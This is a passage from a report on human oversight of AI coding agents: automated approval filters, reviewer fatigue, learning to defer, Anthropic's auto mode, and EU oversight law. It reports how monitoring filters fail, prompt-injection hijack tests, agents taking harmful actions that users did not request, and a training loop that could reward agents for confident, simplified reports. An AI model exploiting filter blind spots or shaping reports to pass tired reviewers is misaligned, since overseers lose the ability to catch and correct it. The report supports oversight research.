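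The largest loss is the 180 reads. If an agent opens a file of passwords and does nothing else unusual, the new screen doesn't show it. The team could add a row whenever an agent opens a sensitive file, but this works only for files that someone has listed.

Nobody has tested this screen. A fair test would give some people the old log and others the new rows, with the same planted faults in both. Some faults should be among the file reads, because a test that planted them only where the new screen has rows would measure its benefits but not whether it makes people miss faults elsewhere.

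## Dividing oversight between people and automated checks

Even with a well-designed screen, a person still has to check everything on it. A team can instead let software check most of an agent's actions and send only some to a person. How well this works depends on which actions the software sends and whether the person examines them more carefully than before.

### Choosing what a person reviews

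There are four common ways to choose, and a team can combine them:

| Basis | What the person reviews | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Actions that could do the most harm, such as deleting a database | Harmful actions that nobody thought to list |
| Uncertainty | Actions the software is least sure about | Errors the software makes confidently |
| Chance | A random share of all actions | Most rare dangers, if the share is small |
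| Capacity | More actions when the reviewer is fresh, fewer when they are tired or busy | Dangers that arrive at a bad time |

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a simple risk-based system prototyped by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small AI model looked at each action an agent proposed, approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack.

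Researchers call a more formal approach "learning to defer". For each item, the software compares its own chance of being right with the person's, and passes the item on if

P(person is right) ≥ P(software's best answer is right)

A simple rule is to assign each decision to the software or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right. Suppose the software estimates an 85% chance that a command is harmless, and the reviewer judges such commands correctly 90% of the time. The reviewer gets the command. If tiredness lowers the reviewer's accuracy to 75%, the software decides instead. This rule treats all errors as equally bad, so a team would have to weight each kind of error by the harm it causes before using the rule on commands that can destroy data.

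The rule also depends on the software detecting when it might be wrong. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EDPS, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. A random sample helps because it includes some actions to which the software assigned high confidence.

### Adjusting to the reviewer's capacity

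Adaptive automation moves work between person and machine to keep the person's load manageable, whereas most routing systems are designed as if the reviewer were equally capable all day. Conklin and colleagues note that earlier systems shifted work when brain activity, heart rate or a rise in errors suggested overload. Researchers can classify workload with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory using several body-worn and eye-tracking sensors, but such equipment is hard to use during a real shift.

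Two recent methods estimate a person's capacity without sensors. The first, described by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, counts how many items the person has handled. It assumes that accuracy improves as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. One example reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and ends at 70%. The software learns when to use the reviewer's limited attention, and it made more accurate decisions than methods that assumed constant human performance.

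However, the reviewers were simulated and tired exactly as the model assumes. They never recovered during a session, whereas real people often improve after a break. They also tired only from items they handled, so someone who had watched a quiet screen for an hour would count as fresh.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead use the person's recent record of right and wrong decisions, so the software can follow changes that fit no standard curve. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose false alarms rose from 17.3% of healthy cases in the early morning to 28.3% in the late morning. In laboratory vigilance tasks, false alarms usually fall over time, so a method that assumed the laboratory pattern would have misjudged these radiologists.

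Mou and colleagues also tested their method on simulated reviewers, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real people labelling images. In real oversight, the software would need data on which decisions were correct, and that might take months to emerge. It also learns only from the items it sends, so if it stops sending work to a tired reviewer who makes a mistake, it may not detect that they have recovered after lunch. Planted faults could help with both problems, because their answers are known immediately and the software can send them at any time.

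Conklin and colleagues propose estimating capacity from the work environment. On their submarine, the ship's systems already record much of what keeps the technician busy. A powered weapon, more than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in the past hour would each count as high load. The software combines this with an estimate of the risk in each security alert, based partly on the AI's confidence and the length of its reasoning. It then chooses one of four actions:

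- handle the alert automatically and log it
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step
- ask the technician to check the full reasoning
- send the alert to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate

As the technician gets busier, an alert has to be more important to reach them. To avoid missing attacks at busy times, the software separately estimates how exposed the submarine is to intrusion. During a routine communications session, the technician is free and the network is exposed, so more alerts get through. When the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, the software holds back minor alerts. The hardest case is when the technician is busy and exposure is high. Under the proposal, the decision then depends largely on how important the alert is and whether help is available.

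The central claim, that these measurements predict how well people review alerts, is untested. Conklin and colleagues call it "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result" and say the thresholds need calibration. The capacity estimate also includes alert volume, so an attacker who triggered many harmless alerts might cause the software to hide more from the technician. The proposal's two safeguards are to keep every hidden alert for later audit and to regularly make the technician review a sample.

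An office could try something similar using the number of agents waiting, scheduled meetings and the time since the last break. Testing this would require planting faults at busy and quiet times and checking whether these measurements predict missed faults better than the AI's confidence alone.

### How much a filter could help

Suppose a team's agents take 2,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If people review every action and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, they stop about 1.4 a day. Now suppose an automated filter passes 100 actions to a rested reviewer, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. They stop

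10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2

The filter also saves time. Reviewing 2,000 actions at 16 seconds each takes almost nine hours, while carefully reviewing 100 actions at two minutes each takes three hours and twenty minutes.

Most of the gain comes from the assumption that the reviewer becomes more careful:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions stopped, of 10 |
|---|---|
| People review everything and catch 13.6% | 1.4 |
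| Filter passes on 9, reviewer catches 80% | 7.2 |
| Filter passes on 9, reviewer catches 50% | 4.5 |
| Filter passes on 5, reviewer catches 80% | 4.0 |
| Filter passes on 9, reviewer still catches 13.6% | 1.2 |
| Filter blocks 9 itself, nobody reviews them | 9.0 |

If the reviewer keeps clicking "approve" as before, the filter makes things slightly worse, because it hides one dangerous action and the reviewer approves most of the rest. The reviewer's catch rate may improve somewhat, because the share of dangerous actions in the queue rises from 0.5% to 9%, and people find targets more reliably when they are less rare. But fewer prompts alone did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. A team should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate after installing a filter instead of assuming 80%.

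In the last row, the reviewer lets through 1.8 dangerous actions a day that the filter could have blocked, but can also release most of the 91 harmless actions that the filter flagged by mistake. This trade makes sense when blocking harmless work is very disruptive and a missed danger does fairly little harm. For irreversible actions, it may be better to require approval from both the filter and the reviewer, so that either can block the action.

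### When the filter and the reviewer miss the same things

Anthropic ran its own filter on the commands that its testers had seen. Anthropic reports that the filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals give the overlap:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Filter allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the filter blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. If their errors had been independent of the filter's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands the filter missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

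The effect of shared errors depends on the person's role. If an action is stopped only when the filter flags it and the person then objects, shared errors do no extra harm. Suppose that out of 10 dangerous actions, the filter would miss 1 and the reviewer, if shown all 10, would miss 2. Together they stop 8 if the reviewer would also have missed the one the filter misses, and 7 otherwise.

A person acting as a backup adds less when they catch the same dangers as the automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, blocking a command whenever either the filter or the tester objected would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the filter alone. A careful specialist might add more than these testers did, but only by recognising the kinds of danger that the filter misses.

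Shared errors also make audits misleading. In the example with 2,000 actions, the filter allows 1,900 a day, one of them dangerous. A random daily sample of 100 allowed actions would include a dangerous one about once every 19 days. A reviewer who caught 80% of them would find one about every 24 days. If the reviewer, like the testers, were only about a third as good at spotting dangers the filter had missed, finding one would take about 68 days. A team that still assumed an 80% catch rate would then estimate that the filter missed about a third as many dangerous actions as it did.

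Showing reviewers the filter's assessment can lead them to repeat its mistakes. The EDPS report describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. A reviewer could avoid some of these errors by judging an action before seeing why the filter flagged it.

An attacker might also find a type of command that the filter always allows. If all ten dangerous actions on one day are of that type, the filter sends none to the reviewer, and even a perfect reviewer stops none. If people reviewed every action instead and caught that type at their usual rate, they would still stop one or two. Average catch rates are therefore a poor guide to protection against someone who is studying the filter.

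### Anthropic's move to automated approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another default. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in when Anthropic announced the August change, to give administrators time to review it.

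The filter checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user therefore takes over when the session is going badly, possibly after not following it for hours. Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem suggest that people decide more slowly when they take over this way.

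Besides the tester experiment, Anthropic supports the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in all sessions.

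Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the filter with artificial attacks. After Anthropic improved the filter, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much protection the filter added.

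Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand still applies, and some users already follow it. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each step when an agent works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. These users decide for themselves which actions are risky enough to need human review, which works only if they recognise a high-stakes task before it starts.

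### The case for and against removing routine approval

The strongest argument for removing routine prompts is that people catch so little with them. Anthropic's testers would have added almost nothing to what the filter caught. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue more generally that human attention is very poorly suited to watching a machine for rare failures. They want designers to give more of this work to machines instead of trying to train people out of their limits, though they accept that nobody has shown these limits to be fixed.

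Fewer prompts can still lead to more review later. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though these customers may differ from others in ways that explain the increase. If auto mode does cause it, code reviewers who were busy 80% of the time would then be busy 100% of the time, and in the simplest queue model their backlog would grow without limit.

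One objection to automated approval is that it leaves someone responsible for actions they never saw. The Gusto engineer said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." But asking a person to approve an action does not guarantee real control either. The EDPS report describes a system that sorted Polish job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers could formally overrule it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. When people have so little chance to overrule a system, requiring their approval mainly makes them take the blame for its decisions.

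Lost skill is a more serious concern. Someone who no longer reviews ordinary commands may be less able to judge an unusual one. However, people who click "approve" without reading get very little practice, so removing the prompt should reduce their skill only slightly. The minority who read commands carefully would lose more.

The filter's errors are also hard to see. The user may notice the delay when it wrongly blocks a harmless action, but if it wrongly allows a dangerous one, the mistake may go unnoticed until the damage appears. Sharpe and colleagues add that each member of a team may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a problem, though they note very little research on this.

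On balance, the evidence favours automated approval for routine, reversible actions, as long as someone regularly tests the filter by planting dangerous actions for it to catch. It gives much less support for leaving irreversible actions to a filter alone, because even an 11% miss rate is high if one miss can delete a company's only copy of its data.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Extending Bainbridge's point that unpractised skills deteriorate, they argue that people who delegate work to agents lose touch with its details, find mistakes harder to recognise and rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting a confidently worded summary.

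They also describe a feedback loop that could arise if developers treat people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for confident, simplified reports. Those reports would make the next round of oversight worse, even if no developer intended it.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole chain is limited, and much of it concerns general AI use rather than oversight. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but a difference in brain activity does not by itself show a lasting loss of skill. Oversight can also improve, as it did in Dissanayake's coding experiment once participants had seen their first results. Whether overseers lose or gain skill may therefore depend partly on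 whether anyone tells them what they missed.

Mitchell and colleagues group their proposals into six categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Let people decide whether and when to see the AI's answer |
| Decision design | Define what an agent may do alone, and let programs check what needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Check whether people spend longer on more complex work, and give them a break if they miss planted faults |
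| Training and exercises | Have people regularly do the underlying task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs between shifts |
| Role design | Separate the overseer from anyone who benefits from approval, and drop targets that reward volume |

These proposals are compatible with automated filters because they include automatic checks and limits on what needs approval. Role separation would be a bigger change for programmers, who usually approve the work of agents they use to meet their own deadlines. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

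They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents may improve faster than people can adapt. The difference in workload is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. A study could help settle this by having some overseers regularly do the work without AI, then comparing how many planted faults they and other overseers catch after a year.

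### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses creditworthiness. A coding agent would not be covered just because it writes code. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer.

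Under Article 14, reproduced in European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to the job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
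- stop it safely

For some remote biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management.

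Article 14 mentions automation bias but not workload, fatigue or working hours. Its general requirement for effective oversight could still matter to an employer who gives one person 2,000 decisions a day. Responsibility is harder to assign, because a developer can provide a good stop button but may not control how many systems one employee has to watch. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between developers and the organisations that use their systems.

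Some non-binding guidance goes further. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI regulator, recommends training and a "forced error" mode that tests whether people trust the system too much. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes questions on whether reviewers have a maximum quota for each shift, are free of other tasks while reviewing, and get "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It also recommends rotation, planted anomalies and audits of a sample of decisions. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and it does not specify how large a quota or how long a cool-down should be.

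The effect of Article 14 will also depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A company with trained reviewers and a working stop button could pass a checklist even if those reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, whereas a seeded test would reveal the low detection rate.

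### Limits on working hours

Aviation has had binding limits on duty time for decades. In the United States, Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations limits a two-pilot airline crew to eight or nine hours of flying, depending on when they start. Section 65.47 limits control tower operators to ten consecutive hours of duty, except in emergencies, and requires a full day off each week. Britain requires air traffic controllers to take breaks totalling at least 30 minutes after no more than two hours of continuous work.

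Shift limits mainly protect against sleepiness and accumulated fatigue, and do little about a decline in detection that can begin within minutes. Britain's two-hour limit for air traffic controllers is much longer than the half-hour in which most of the laboratory decline occurs, or the 20 minutes that EU airport screeners may spend viewing X-ray images without a break. A longer limit may suit controllers, who actively direct aircraft, better than people who mostly wait for a machine to fail. Sharpe and colleagues report that there are no agreed standards for how long people should monitor continuously, and recommend that regulators check shift and break rules against research on attention.

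Rules for people who oversee AI agents would also need to limit the number of decisions each person makes, because an eight-hour shift can contain 50 actions or 2,000. If a careful review takes two minutes, a reviewer who works four half-hour watches a day can handle 60 actions. The filter in the earlier example sends 100 actions for review, so the team would need a second reviewer.
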